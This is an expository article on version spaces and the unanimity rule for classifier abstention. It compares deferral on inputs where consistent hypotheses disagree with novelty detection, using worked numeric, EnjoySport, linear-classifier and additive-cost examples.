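# Novel inputs on which all data-consistent hypotheses agree

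## Unfamiliar inputs and ambiguous inputs

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new cases. For example, it might learn from photographs marked "dog" or "cat" and then label unmarked ones. Eventually it will receive an input its makers did not plan for, and they must choose whether it should answer anyway or defer. Deferral, also called abstention, means passing the case to a person or falling back on a safe default.

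An input is unfamiliar if it looks unlike anything in the training examples. It is ambiguous if several rules fit those examples equally well but give the input different labels. Either can be a reason to defer. An input can have one property without the other, so a system that defers when inputs are unfamiliar and a system that defers when they are ambiguous will defer on different inputs.

### Rules that fit the examples

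Suppose every dog in the training photographs stands on a lawn and every cat lies on a sofa. The rule "dog if the animal has a dog's shape, otherwise cat" fits all of these photographs, and so does "dog if there is grass in the picture, otherwise cat". Each rule is a *hypothesis*, a candidate rule that assigns a label (or, in other settings, a number or an action) to every possible input, including unseen ones. The *hypothesis set* contains all the rules the learner will consider, and it is fixed before the learner sees any data. The *version space* contains the rules in that set that label every training example correctly.

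The term goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a procedure that keeps every rule consistent with the examples so far and eliminates those that conflict with each new one, and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The definition has barely changed since. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, write it much as follows, with H for the hypothesis set and S for the labelled examples:

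V(S) = { h in H : h(x) = y for every example (x, y) in S }

An input is *settled* if every hypothesis in the version space gives it the same label, and *disputed* if at least two of them differ. *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) uses the terms "agreement region" and "disagreement region" for the same division. An ink drawing of a dog on grass is settled, even though the classifier has never received a drawing, because the shape rule and the grass rule both return "dog". A photograph of a dog on a sofa is disputed, even though the training set contains many dogs and many sofas.

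The *unanimity rule* is to answer on settled inputs and defer on disputed ones. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, applied it to programs that translate questions into a formal language. Their motivating example is a user who asks how many painkillers to take, where "don't know" is much better than a wrong number. They call settled inputs "safe", which is justified only if the true rule is in the hypothesis set, an assumption known as *realizability*. Edelman and Goel's learner first makes the same check and, if only one label is still possible for an input, predicts that label. It weighs further considerations only when both labels are possible.

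A *novelty detector* uses a measure of distance or typicality to score how different a new input is from the training inputs, and defers when the score passes a threshold. It does not check whether the surviving hypotheses agree on that input.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of deferral, makes a similar-looking distinction that can mislead, between "novelty rejection" and "ambiguity rejection". Novelty rejection is what a novelty detector does. Ambiguity in the survey's sense covers cases where the classes overlap, so that the same features can go with either label, and cases where the true rule lies outside the hypothesis set. As the survey notes, more training data resolves neither. But more data can often resolve a disputed input, because one well-chosen label can eliminate the rules that cause the disagreement. An input can also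 be ambiguous in the survey's sense without being disputed. For example, a photograph too blurred for anyone to tell dog from cat remains ambiguous even when only one hypothesis is left.

### A worked example with numbers

The dog example depends on some guesswork about what counts as a dog's shape, which an example with numbers avoids. In *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines having a numerical concept in mind and answering yes for 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no for 4, 14 and 28.

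If the hypothesis set contains two rules, "odd" and "prime", both are in the version space because both fit all seven answers. The number 1,000 is neither odd nor prime, so it is settled as a no, while 1,009 is both, so it is settled as a yes. The rules disagree on 1,001, which is odd but not prime (7 × 11 × 13), so it is disputed.

All three numbers are about equally far from the nearest training number, 28, at distances of 972, 973 and 981. A novelty detector that measures distance along the number line will almost certainly stop all three or none, because its threshold is unlikely to fall between 972 and 981. The unanimity rule, however, stops only 1,001.

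A third rule from the Arbital page, "odd, between 3 and 19", fits the seven answers as well as the other two do.

| Number | "Odd" | "Prime" | "Odd, between 3 and 19" | Status under the first two rules | Status under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | settled, yes | settled, yes |
| 9 | yes | no | yes | disputed | disputed |
| 1,000 | no | no | no | settled, no | settled, no |
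| 1,001 | yes | no | no | disputed | disputed |
| 1,009 | yes | yes | no | settled, yes | disputed |

The status of 1,009 has changed, although the number and the training data are the same. An input is therefore settled only relative to a hypothesis set, and a claim that the data determine an answer is incomplete without a statement of that set. Enlarging the set can make a settled input disputed but cannot make a disputed input settled, as long as some rule in the original set fits the data.

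Extra data work in the other direction. Suppose Yudkowsky is asked about 9 and answers no. That eliminates "odd" and "odd, between 3 and 19" together, and leaves only "prime". The number 1,009 is settled again, and so is 1,001. A single label for a number in the middle of the old data has fixed the answers for numbers near a thousand. (A yes for 9 would have been less useful. It eliminates only "prime", and the remaining two rules still disagree about both numbers.)

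The hypothesis set can also be too broad. Arbital lists the rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", which is conservative but not simple. With that rule in the set, no new number can ever be settled as a yes. If the set also includes "every number except 4, 14 and 28", every number outside the training data is disputed, including 1,000. A learner that considers every conceivable rule has no settled inputs except those it has already seen, so the unanimity rule is useful only when the hypothesis set excludes some conceivable rules.

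### Four combinations

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the hypotheses can agree or disagree on it, which gives four kinds of input. The picture examples below use the classifier with dogs on lawns and cats on sofas, along with the shape rule and the grass rule. The number examples use the set containing "odd" and "prime".

| Kind of input | Picture | Number | Novelty detector | Unanimity rule |
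|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and settled | Photograph of another dog on a lawn | 7 | answers | answers |
| Familiar and disputed | Photograph of a dog on a sofa | 9 | answers | defers |
| Unfamiliar and settled | Drawing of a dog on grass | 1,009 | defers | answers |
| Unfamiliar and disputed | Drawing of a dog on blank paper | 1,001 | defers | defers |

A novelty detector is likely to miss the photograph of the dog on the sofa. The photograph may not look unusual, since dogs, sofas and photographs all occur in the training set, but a classifier that learned the grass rule will label it "cat". The detector makes the opposite mistake with the drawing of the dog on grass, sending it to a human even though all the rules under consideration give it the same label.

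How much that second drawback matters depends on the kind of novelty. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish shifts that preserve the label, such as going from natural images to cartoons or from handwriting to type, from shifts that introduce classes the model has never learned, such as an airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. A *style shift*, in which a familiar category appears in a new manner, preserves the label. Li and colleagues argue that for many such shifts, users would rather have a model that handles the change than one that only flags it.

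Drawings of dogs may not be settled for real image classifiers, because a neural network can represent far more hypotheses than the shape rule and the grass rule. Some of these rules depend on the texture of fur and fail on a line drawing. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network handles renditions, such as drawings and paintings, after training only on natural images. They trained CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions, on 57 million images after filtering out renditions. It labelled 39.7% of natural test images correctly but only 17.8% of renditions. When they replaced 13 million of the training images with renditions, accuracy on natural images was almost unchanged, at 39.0%, while accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%.

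These two networks are about equally good on photographs, but their scores on the renditions differ by 23 percentage points, averaged over the test sets, so they must label at least 23% of the renditions differently on average. Neither fits its training data perfectly, so they do not strictly belong to a version space. Still, the comparison suggests that performance on photographs does not determine the labels of many drawings, much as the seven answers leave 1,009 undetermined once the third rule is included. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), models trained on more styles did better on an unseen style, but not as well as a model trained on similar samples.

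### Where the question comes from

Work on AI safety took up ambiguity and atypicality as separate problems in 2016, when *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, set out eight research topics for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One, called *inductive ambiguity identification*, is how to train a system to notice and report when its training data do not determine how to classify a new case. Taylor and colleagues were concerned about systems that learn human preferences from examples and then face decisions the examples do not cover.

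They introduce the problem with a parable. The US army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. Researchers then find that the network has learned to sort pictures by brightness, because all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one.

The tank story probably never happened, so it is best treated as a parable. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation that collects versions printed since 1992, found no primary source and many contradictions. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the network relies on the clouds, the shadows or how the film was developed. Taylor and colleagues credit the story to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Stuart Dreyfus, but in the Dreyfus version the network looks for tanks hidden in a wood, and there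 is no second army. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s and suggesting that the network presented there had only learned to distinguish bright pictures from dim ones. There is no record that anyone confirmed his guess. Taylor and colleagues also give an anecdote with a named source. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told them that a classifier in his laboratory identified bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, which varied with the day the slides were made.

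The parable is a good illustration because it contains two explicit hypotheses, "tank type" and "brightness", that both fit every picture. They give different labels to a sunlit American tank. Taylor and colleagues describe how a "Knows What It Knows" learner, which classifies only when all its remaining plausible hypotheses agree, would ask a human for the label. They regard the underlying challenge as the one Amodei and colleagues discuss in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) under robustness to distributional change, where one remedy is to detect novelty and then consult a human. The two remedies differ, though, for a sunlit Soviet tank in a desert. If the training pictures show only forests, a novelty detector may well flag the desert picture, but the "Knows What It Knows" learner would classify it without asking because both hypotheses label it Soviet.

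The agenda's other relevant topic, *conservative concepts*, concerns what a system might make rather than what it might be shown. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to produce a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also admit extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make but which nobody wants. The narrowest rule admits only the 10,000 originals, just as "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" admits no new number, so the system can produce nothing. Taylor and colleagues want a concept that excludes strange instances but still allows a new, ordinary screwdriver.

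They suggest that progress on ambiguity could help here, because the conservative concept might be defined as the set of instances that are unambiguously positive, or settled as a yes in the vocabulary above. This works only if the hypothesis set contains a rule that depends on size. If every surviving rule ignores size, a screwdriver two millimetres long is unambiguously a screwdriver, and the definition includes an object it was meant to exclude. A rule with a size limit makes the tiny screwdriver disputed, just as the rule "odd, between 3 and 19" made 1,009 disputed.

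## Testing whether every consistent hypothesis agrees

To follow the unanimity rule, a learner has to check whether all the consistent hypotheses agree on an input. A person can compare the answers of two or three hypotheses, as in the example with odd and prime numbers, but a learner with hundreds or infinitely many needs a procedure. Exact procedures exist for some hypothesis sets, and none of them measures how unusual the input is.

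### Striking hypotheses off a list

The most direct procedure is to list every hypothesis, remove those that mislabel a training example, and compare the labels that the rest give to the new input. Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* calls the first two steps "list-then-eliminate". In its running example, EnjoySport, the task is to predict whether a friend, Aldo, will enjoy a water sport on a given day. Each day is described by six attributes, and the learner has four training examples.

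| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | sunny | sunny | rainy | sunny |
| Air | warm | warm | cold | warm |
| Humidity | normal | high | high | high |
| Wind | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Water | warm | warm | warm | cool |
| Forecast | same | same | change | change |
| Enjoyed? | yes | yes | no | yes |

For each attribute, a hypothesis such as "sunny, with warm air" either requires one particular value or allows any value, and it predicts "yes" only for days that meet all its requirements. There are four options for the sky (sunny, cloudy, rainy or any) and three for each of the other five attributes, which makes 4 × 3⁵ = 972 hypotheses. One more hypothesis, which predicts "no" for every day, brings the total to 973.

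Day 1 eliminates most of them. A hypothesis that accepts day 1 must, for each attribute, either demand that day's value or accept any value, so only 2⁶ = 64 survive. Day 2 differs from day 1 only in its humidity, and Aldo enjoyed both, so every hypothesis with a humidity requirement goes and 32 remain. Day 3 eliminates just four, the ones with no requirement for the sky, the air or the forecast, because they would wrongly accept it. Day 4 rules out any demand for warm water or an unchanged forecast. That leaves six hypotheses:

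- sunny, warm air and strong wind
- sunny and strong wind
- warm air and strong wind
- sunny and warm air
- sunny
- warm air

### Storing only the boundaries

A computer can easily list 973 hypotheses, but the number grows very quickly as attributes are added. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, there are more than 10²³ hypotheses of this form. Mitchell's *candidate-elimination algorithm* finds the same consistent hypotheses without listing them.

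The algorithm relies on ordering hypotheses by generality. One hypothesis is *more general* than another if it accepts everything the other accepts and more. "Sunny" is more general than "sunny and warm air", but neither "sunny" nor "warm air" is more general than the other, since each accepts days that the other rejects. The algorithm stores only the *specific boundary*, which contains the most specific hypotheses in the version space, and the *general boundary*, which contains the most general ones.

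These two sets are enough to recover all the survivors. Any hypothesis that lies between a member of the specific boundary and a member of the general boundary fits the data. It accepts every "yes" example because the more specific hypothesis does, and it rejects every "no" example because the more general one does. The chapter also states the converse, that every survivor lies between the boundaries, provided that both are well defined.

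A "yes" example loosens the specific boundary just enough to accept it, and a "no" example tightens the general boundary just enough to reject it. For Aldo's four days, the boundaries move as follows.

| After | Specific boundary | General boundary | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | accept no day | accept every day | 973 |
| Day 1, yes | all six values of day 1 | accept every day | 64 |
| Day 2, yes | the same, with any humidity | accept every day | 32 |
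| Day 3, no | unchanged | "sunny"; "warm air"; "forecast same" | 28 |
| Day 4, yes | "sunny, warm air and strong wind" | "sunny"; "warm air" | 6 |

After day 3, the algorithm must find the loosest requirements that exclude that day. Requiring normal humidity would exclude it, but would also exclude day 2, which Aldo enjoyed. Only three single requirements exclude day 3 while still accepting both earlier days. Day 4 then eliminates one of these, "forecast same", because Aldo enjoyed that day even though the forecast was for a change.

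The boundaries also give a quick test for a new input:

- If every hypothesis in the specific boundary accepts the input, it is settled as a yes. All other survivors are at least as general as one of these, so they accept it too.
- If no hypothesis in the general boundary accepts it, it is settled as a no, because all other survivors are at least as demanding as one of these.
- Otherwise it is disputed. At least one hypothesis in the specific boundary rejects it and at least one in the general boundary accepts it, and both of these are survivors.

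### Four new days

The chapter applies the test to four new days, A to D, all with normal humidity. The table shows how each surviving hypothesis labels them.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky and air | sunny, warm | rainy, cold | sunny, warm | sunny, cold |
| Wind | strong | light | light | strong |
| Water and forecast | cool, change | warm, same | warm, same | warm, same |
| "Sunny, warm air and strong wind" | yes | no | no | no |
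| "Sunny and strong wind" | yes | no | no | yes |
| "Warm air and strong wind" | yes | no | no | no |
| "Sunny and warm air" | yes | no | yes | no |
| "Sunny" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Warm air" | yes | no | yes | no |
| Votes for yes | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Attributes that differ from the nearest training day | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Every consistent hypothesis classifies day A as a yes and day B as a no. The boundary test gives both results without the full table. The single hypothesis in the specific boundary accepts A, and neither "sunny" nor "warm air" accepts B. The hypotheses disagree about days C and D.

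The wind was strong on all four training days, so the light wind on days B and C is new to the learner. A novelty detector that flags unseen values would flag both days. But the new value makes no difference to B, because every surviving hypothesis requires a sunny sky, warm air or both, and B has neither. On day C, the sky and air meet every surviving hypothesis's requirements, so the answer depends only on whether Aldo needs a strong wind. Three of the hypotheses require one and three do not. The training days could not have resolved this, since the wind never varied.

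Counting how many attributes differ from the training days would not separate the settled days from the disputed ones either. Day B is settled even though it differs from every training day in at least three attributes. Day C differs from day 1 only in wind, and the consistent hypotheses split evenly on it.

The six attributes allow 96 different days. The remaining hypotheses all agree on 40 of them. They accept the 8 that are sunny and warm with a strong wind, and reject the 32 that are cold and either cloudy or rainy. Only 4 of those 40 days were in the training data.

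The votes on a disputed day also contain some information. On day D, four of the surviving hypotheses predict "no" and two predict "yes". According to the chapter, if all the hypotheses were equally probable at the start, the share predicting "yes" would be the probability that the answer is yes, so a learner could follow the majority and report its confidence. Under the unanimity rule, the learner defers on D, as it does on C.

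If a person then labels C, either answer eliminates three of the six hypotheses in the version space, which makes C the best kind of input to ask about. Three well-chosen questions are always enough to identify Aldo's rule if it is among the six. Asking about A or B would waste the person's time. If the true rule is in the version space, the person will give the label that all six hypotheses already predict, which eliminates none of them.

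### Trying both labels

Boundary sets do not always exist. Suppose each hypothesis accepts the numbers strictly between two limits, and the learner knows that 2 and 5 are both accepted. "Between 1.9 and 5.1" fits, but "between 1.99 and 5.01" also fits and is more specific. Because the limits can always move closer to 2 and 5, no consistent hypothesis is the most specific, and the learner has no most-specific boundary to store.

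A second procedure avoids this problem because it does not describe the version space at all. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call it a "lazy" method, since the learner does no work in advance and runs the test only when a new input arrives. The *opposite-label test* has three steps:

1. Add the new input to the training data with the label "yes", and check whether any hypothesis fits the enlarged data.
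2. Replace that label with "no", and check again.
3. If some hypothesis fits in both cases, the input is disputed. If one fits in only one case, the input is settled with that label.

The test is exact. A hypothesis that fits the enlarged data also fits the original data, so it belongs to the version space, and it gives the new input the label that the learner added. If both checks succeed, the learner has found two survivors that disagree. If one check fails, no survivor gives the input that label. (El-Yaniv and Wiener's formal statement has the word "either" where their proof requires "both".)

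In practice, one check is often enough. A learner that has already found a hypothesis consistent with its training data can use it to label the new input, and then only needs to check whether any other consistent hypothesis gives the opposite label.

El-Yaniv and Wiener note that their method closely resembles a 1994 algorithm by Cohn and colleagues, which goes through unlabelled examples and requests a label only when the surviving hypotheses disagree. A learner can therefore use the same test to choose which examples to have labelled during training and which inputs to pass to a person afterwards.

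If both checks fail, no hypothesis fits the original training data, so the version space is empty. This can happen because a training label is wrong, or because the true rule is something like "sunny or cloudy", which a list of requirements cannot express. Every input then formally counts as settled, since there are no hypotheses to disagree. A learner should therefore report a double failure as a fault and never treat it as agreement.

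The test's practicality depends on how hard it is to check whether any hypothesis fits the examples, which researchers call the *consistency problem*. *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) gives a simple method for lists of requirements. For each attribute, the method finds the narrowest requirement that all the "yes" examples meet, then combines these requirements into one hypothesis. This hypothesis fits if it rejects every "no" example. If it accepts one, no list of requirements can fit, because any other list that accepts all the "yes" examples is at least as general and so accepts the same "no" example.

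Suppose the learner adds day B to Aldo's days as a "yes". Days 1, 2, 4 and B have no attribute value in common, so the narrowest hypothesis that accepts all four has no requirements. It accepts day 3, which is a "no", so the check fails and B is settled as a "no". If the learner adds day C as a "yes" instead, the narrowest hypothesis is "sunny and warm air", which correctly rejects day 3. If the learner adds C as a "no", the hypothesis "sunny, warm air and strong wind" fits the data. Both checks succeed, so C is disputed.

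### The test for linear classifiers

A *linear classifier* divides its inputs with a straight line, or a flat surface in more than two dimensions, and labels one side positive and the other negative. There are infinitely many such lines, so a learner cannot list every hypothesis. It also cannot store each of the most specific hypotheses that fit the data. Two lines with different slopes produce positive regions that do not nest inside each other, so each slope that fits the data has its own most specific hypothesis.

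The opposite-label test still works. A linear classifier fits a set of labelled points if some line separates the positives from the negatives, so each of the two checks is a test of *linear separability*. El-Yaniv and Wiener cite a method whose worst-case running time is proportional to *mr*³, where *m* is the number of points and *r* is at most one more than the number of dimensions. With 1,000 points in ten dimensions, *mr*³ is at most about 1.3 million. That is a small amount of work for a computer, but the learner has to repeat it for every new input.

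In a training set of four points in the plane, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are positive, and (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are negative. The vertical axis separates the two classes, and so do many tilted lines.

If the first new point, (10, 0), is labeled positive, the vertical axis still separates the two groups, but if it is labeled negative, no line can. A linear classifier computes a score *ax* + *by* − *c* and labels a point positive when the score is zero or more. This score changes at a constant rate along any straight path. A classifier that fits the training data must therefore label (1, 0), which is halfway between the two positive points, as positive and (−1, 0), which is halfway between the two negative points, as negative. Its score rises from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and must keep rising to (10, 0), so every classifier that fits the training data labels (10, 0) positive.

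The point (0, 3) is much closer to the training data, but consistent classifiers disagree on it. The classifiers "positive if 2*x* + *y* ≥ 0" and "positive if 2*x* − *y* ≥ 0" both label all four training points correctly, but the first labels (0, 3) positive and the second labels it negative. The next table adds two more points for comparison.

| New point | Distance to nearest training point | A survivor that accepts it | A survivor that rejects it | Status |
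|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.4 | *x* ≥ −0.5 | *x* ≥ 0.5 | disputed |
| (0, 3) | 2.2 | 2*x* + *y* ≥ 0 | 2*x* − *y* ≥ 0 | disputed |
| (10, 0) | 9.1 | *x* ≥ 0 | none | settled positive |
| (10, 12) | 14.2 | *x* ≥ 0 | *x* − 0.9*y* ≥ 0 | disputed |

The closest of these points to the training data, (0, 0), and the farthest are both disputed, so no distance threshold could pick out the settled one. Direction matters instead. The settled positives are the points where *x* is at least 1 and *y* is between −*x* and *x*, which form a wedge opening to the right. The settled negatives form the mirror-image wedge on the left, and all other points are disputed.

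### Where exact testing stops being feasible

The boundary method can fail even when each hypothesis is a list of requirements, because the general boundary can grow exponentially with the number of examples. The specific boundary contains at most one hypothesis in this case.

Suppose there are 40 yes-or-no attributes arranged in 20 pairs. The one positive example has all 40 attributes. Each of the 20 negative examples lacks both attributes of a different pair and has all the others. To reject all the negative examples, a hypothesis must require at least one attribute from every pair. The most general consistent hypotheses require exactly one from each, so after 21 examples the general boundary contains 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 hypotheses.

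The opposite-label test is easy to run on the same data. To check whether a new input could be positive, the learner builds the narrowest hypothesis that accepts both the input and the positive example, then checks that hypothesis against the 20 negative examples. The check fails only if the input lacks both attributes of some pair, and in that case every consistent hypothesis labels the input negative.

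*Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* (1992) kept the specific boundary but replaced the general one with a list of the negative examples. In *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (1997) dropped both boundaries. They showed that a learner can carry out most version-space operations directly on the training data, as long as it can solve the consistency problem efficiently, even when the boundaries are infinite or do not exist.

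*Version spaces and the consistency problem* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 2004) showed that a fast solution to the consistency problem is necessary as well as sufficient for a fast agreement test. Suppose a learner could quickly tell whether an input is settled, and with which label. It could then check whether any hypothesis fits a large data set by going through the examples one at a time. If the next example is disputed given the earlier ones, either label fits and the learner can continue. If it is settled, the learner compares the settled label with the actual one and stops if they differ, because no hypothesis fits. A fast agreement test would therefore solve the consistency problem quickly, so the test must be hard wherever the consistency problem is hard.

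Small changes can make the consistency problem hard. Haussler (1989), in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, considered examples that are scenes containing two objects. A typical hypothesis is that the scene contains an object that is both red and large. The problem is difficult because a positive label does not indicate which object met the requirements. Haussler proved that deciding whether any hypothesis of this kind fits a set of scenes is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and none can unless P = NP. He also constructed sets of 2*n* + 2 scenes that leave 2ⁿ surviving hypotheses, none more general than another. Every surviving hypothesis therefore belongs to both boundaries, so storing the boundaries saves no space over listing them all.

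A smaller hypothesis set is not necessarily easier to test. Haussler's 1986 paper shows that finding some list of requirements that fits the data is easy, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard. A designer might limit a learner to short lists to exclude convoluted rules and settle more inputs. To apply the opposite-label test, the learner would then have to determine whether a short enough list exists, and no efficient way to do this is known when the permitted length can vary.

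A very rich hypothesis set can make the test useless, even if it is easy to run. A learner that considers every conceivable rule can't determine the answer for any input outside its training data. For Aldo's 96 days there are 2⁹⁶ such rules, and 2⁹² of them fit the four training days. On any new day, the remaining rules form pairs that differ only in their answer for that day, so the vote is always tied.

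Large neural networks have both difficulties. They are so flexible that some setting of their weights will usually fit the training data whichever label a new input is given, so an exact test would find disagreement on almost every new input. No known efficient method is guaranteed to find such a setting whenever one exists. If training fails to produce a network that gives the opposite label, there may be no such network, or the search may have missed it.

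## Why agreement can reach far from the training data

In the last section, four labelled points were enough to make all the linear classifiers that fit them agree throughout an infinite wedge. This happens because a linear classifier's score changes at a constant rate along any straight line. When every rule in a set obeys a constraint like this, fitting a label at one point limits what a rule can output elsewhere, and the limit need not weaken with distance.

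### Costs that add up

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learner that repeatedly crosses a network of roads and looks for the cheapest route. Three numbers describe each road, and the road's cost is their weighted sum. The learner knows the numbers but not the weights, so each hypothesis is a choice of three weights. After one trip, it knows that road [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and road [1, 0, 0] costs 1.

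These two costs determine the cost of [0, 1, 1], a road the learner has never taken. Every hypothesis is a weighted sum, and [0, 1, 1] is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2. The cost of [0, 0, 1] remains undetermined because no combination of the two known roads produces it.

The weights that fit the data are exactly those of the form [1, 2 − *t*, *t*], where *t* can be any number. The next table compares three of them on four new roads, with the true weights listed first.

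| New road | Distance to nearest known road | Cost with [1, 2, 0] | Cost with [1, 1, 1] | Cost with [1, −98, 100] | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1, 1] | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | settled |
| [0, 0, 1] | 1.4 | 0 | 1 | 100 | disputed |
| [100, 1, 1] | 99 | 102 | 102 | 102 | settled |
| [1, 1, 1.1] | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 | 13 | disputed |

The road [100, 1, 1] is far from anything the learner has seen, but it equals [1, 1, 1] plus 99 times [1, 0, 0], so it must cost 3 + 99 = 102. The road [1, 1, 1.1] is almost identical to a known one, yet its cost could be anything. In both known roads the second and third numbers are equal, so the learner has no evidence about how the cost divides between them. It can determine a road's cost exactly when those two numbers match. In linear algebra, the roads that meet this condition form the *span* of the training inputs, which is everything that scaling and adding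 those inputs can produce.

A learner that overlooks the difference can get stuck on a worse route. Its first route costs 13. If it adopts the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit everything it has seen, it will estimate a cost of 14 for a route that uses [0, 0, 1] roads and never try it, even though that route actually costs 12.

### Small errors can grow

The calculation for [100, 1, 1] relies on exact labels. If each recorded cost can be wrong by up to 0.1, the estimate for [0, 1, 1] can be wrong by up to 0.2, because it combines two recorded costs. For [100, 1, 1], the learner multiplies the cost of [1, 0, 0] by 99, which also multiplies its error by 99. The total error can reach 0.1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10, so the true cost could be anywhere from 92 to 112.

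More generally, if a new input equals *a*₁ times the first training input plus *a*₂ times the second and so on, and each label has an error of at most ε, the prediction's error is at most ε(|*a*₁| + |*a*₂| + …). Large multipliers therefore allow large errors, but a well-chosen training example can make them unnecessary. If the training data also includes the cost of [50, 0, 0] to within 0.1, then [100, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] plus 1.98 times [50, 0, 0], and the largest possible error falls from 10 to about 0.3.

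When the labels contain errors, exact agreement is too strict a test. Even [1, 1, 1], a training input, could cost anything from 2.9 to 3.1, so the surviving hypotheses disagree about it. The learner should instead treat an input as settled when all the surviving answers are within some tolerance of each other, chosen to suit the purpose. With a tolerance of 1, [0, 1, 1] is settled and [100, 1, 1] is not.

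*A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension* (2021) gives a formal version, called ε-dependence, which also covers rules that are not linear. A new input *x* is ε-dependent on earlier inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ if, for every two hypotheses *f* and *g* in the set,

(*f*(*x*₁) − *g*(*x*₁))² + … + (*f*(*x*ₙ) − *g*(*x*ₙ))² ≤ ε² implies |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ ε.

For weighted sums and ε = 0, this is the span test. The requirement is stricter for larger ε. The learner needs two observations of each known road for [0, 1, 1], and 9,802 of each for [100, 1, 1]. Repeating observations helps when the errors are random and average out, but not when an instrument always reads 0.1 too high.

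Closeness to the data also matters somewhat again when there is noise. Li and colleagues describe a learner for noisy costs whose certainty depends partly on how many earlier samples it has and how near they are to the new input.

For some hypothesis sets, distance matters even when the labels are exact. If a learner knows only that the answer changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, two rules that match at a single training point can differ by 2 at a distance of 1 and by 200 at a distance of 100. Because agreement then fades steadily with distance, a novelty detector is a reasonable substitute for the unanimity rule. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) makes a similar distinction: suitable linear families of functions extend exactly beyond the range of the training data, while a bound on the slope gives only approximate agreement. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric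 Statistical Inference* (2024) lists other assumptions that researchers have used to make distant predictions well defined, including repeating patterns, additive effects and causal structure.

### A hidden point

A learner can be certain of an answer without knowing which hypothesis is true. In another example from Li and colleagues, each input's label is its distance from a hidden point in the plane, and each possible location of that point is one hypothesis.

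If the inputs (0, 0) and (6, 0) both have the label 5, the hidden point is 5 away from each, so it is at either (3, 4) or (3, −4). These two candidates are mirror images across the horizontal axis, so every input on that axis is equally far from both. Both therefore give (1000, 0) the same label, about 997.01. They give (3, 1) different labels, 3 and 5, even though it is only about 3.2 from the nearest training point.

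Only a label off the axis can separate the candidates, and any one such label is enough. Until it has one, the learner can answer correctly everywhere on the axis without knowing where the hidden point is.

The agreement depends on every rule being a distance. Li and colleagues show what happens when a learner also considers straight-line formulas. Inputs are single numbers, and each distance rule labels an input with its distance from a hidden number. The learner sees that input 2 has the label 2 and input 8 has the label 4. The only distance rule that fits has a hidden number of 4, which gives input 1 the label 3. The only line that fits is *x*/3 + 4/3, which gives input 1 the label 5/3. If the learner considered just one of these families, the two examples would determine the label of every input. When it considers both, the two remaining rules agree only on 2 and 8, the inputs it has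 already seen.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Many unfamiliar inputs are new combinations of features the learner has seen separately. Suppose each picture has one of two styles and shows one of two animals, and a learner knows the scores for three of the four combinations.

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | 5 | 2 |
| Sketch | 4 | ? |

If every hypothesis adds a number for the style to a number for the animal, a sketch of a dog must score 1. Changing a photo of a cat to a sketch lowers the score by 1, so the same change must lower the dog's score from 2 to 1. The hypotheses can still use different numbers for the styles and animals. One might use photo 0, sketch −1, cat 5 and dog 2, and another photo 3, sketch 2, cat 2 and dog −1, but both give a sketch of a dog the score 1.

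This is the road calculation in another form, since the fourth combination's score equals the sketch-cat score plus the photo-dog score minus the photo-cat score. The answer again depends on the hypothesis set. If the style and animal numbers multiply instead, the missing score must be 4 × 2 ÷ 5 = 1.6. A learner that considers both kinds of rule cannot determine the missing score.

Biologists face the same gap when they have measured cells with one gene switched off and want to predict the effect of switching off two. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) assumes that the effects add up in hidden variables behind the measurements, and studies when such predictions are possible.

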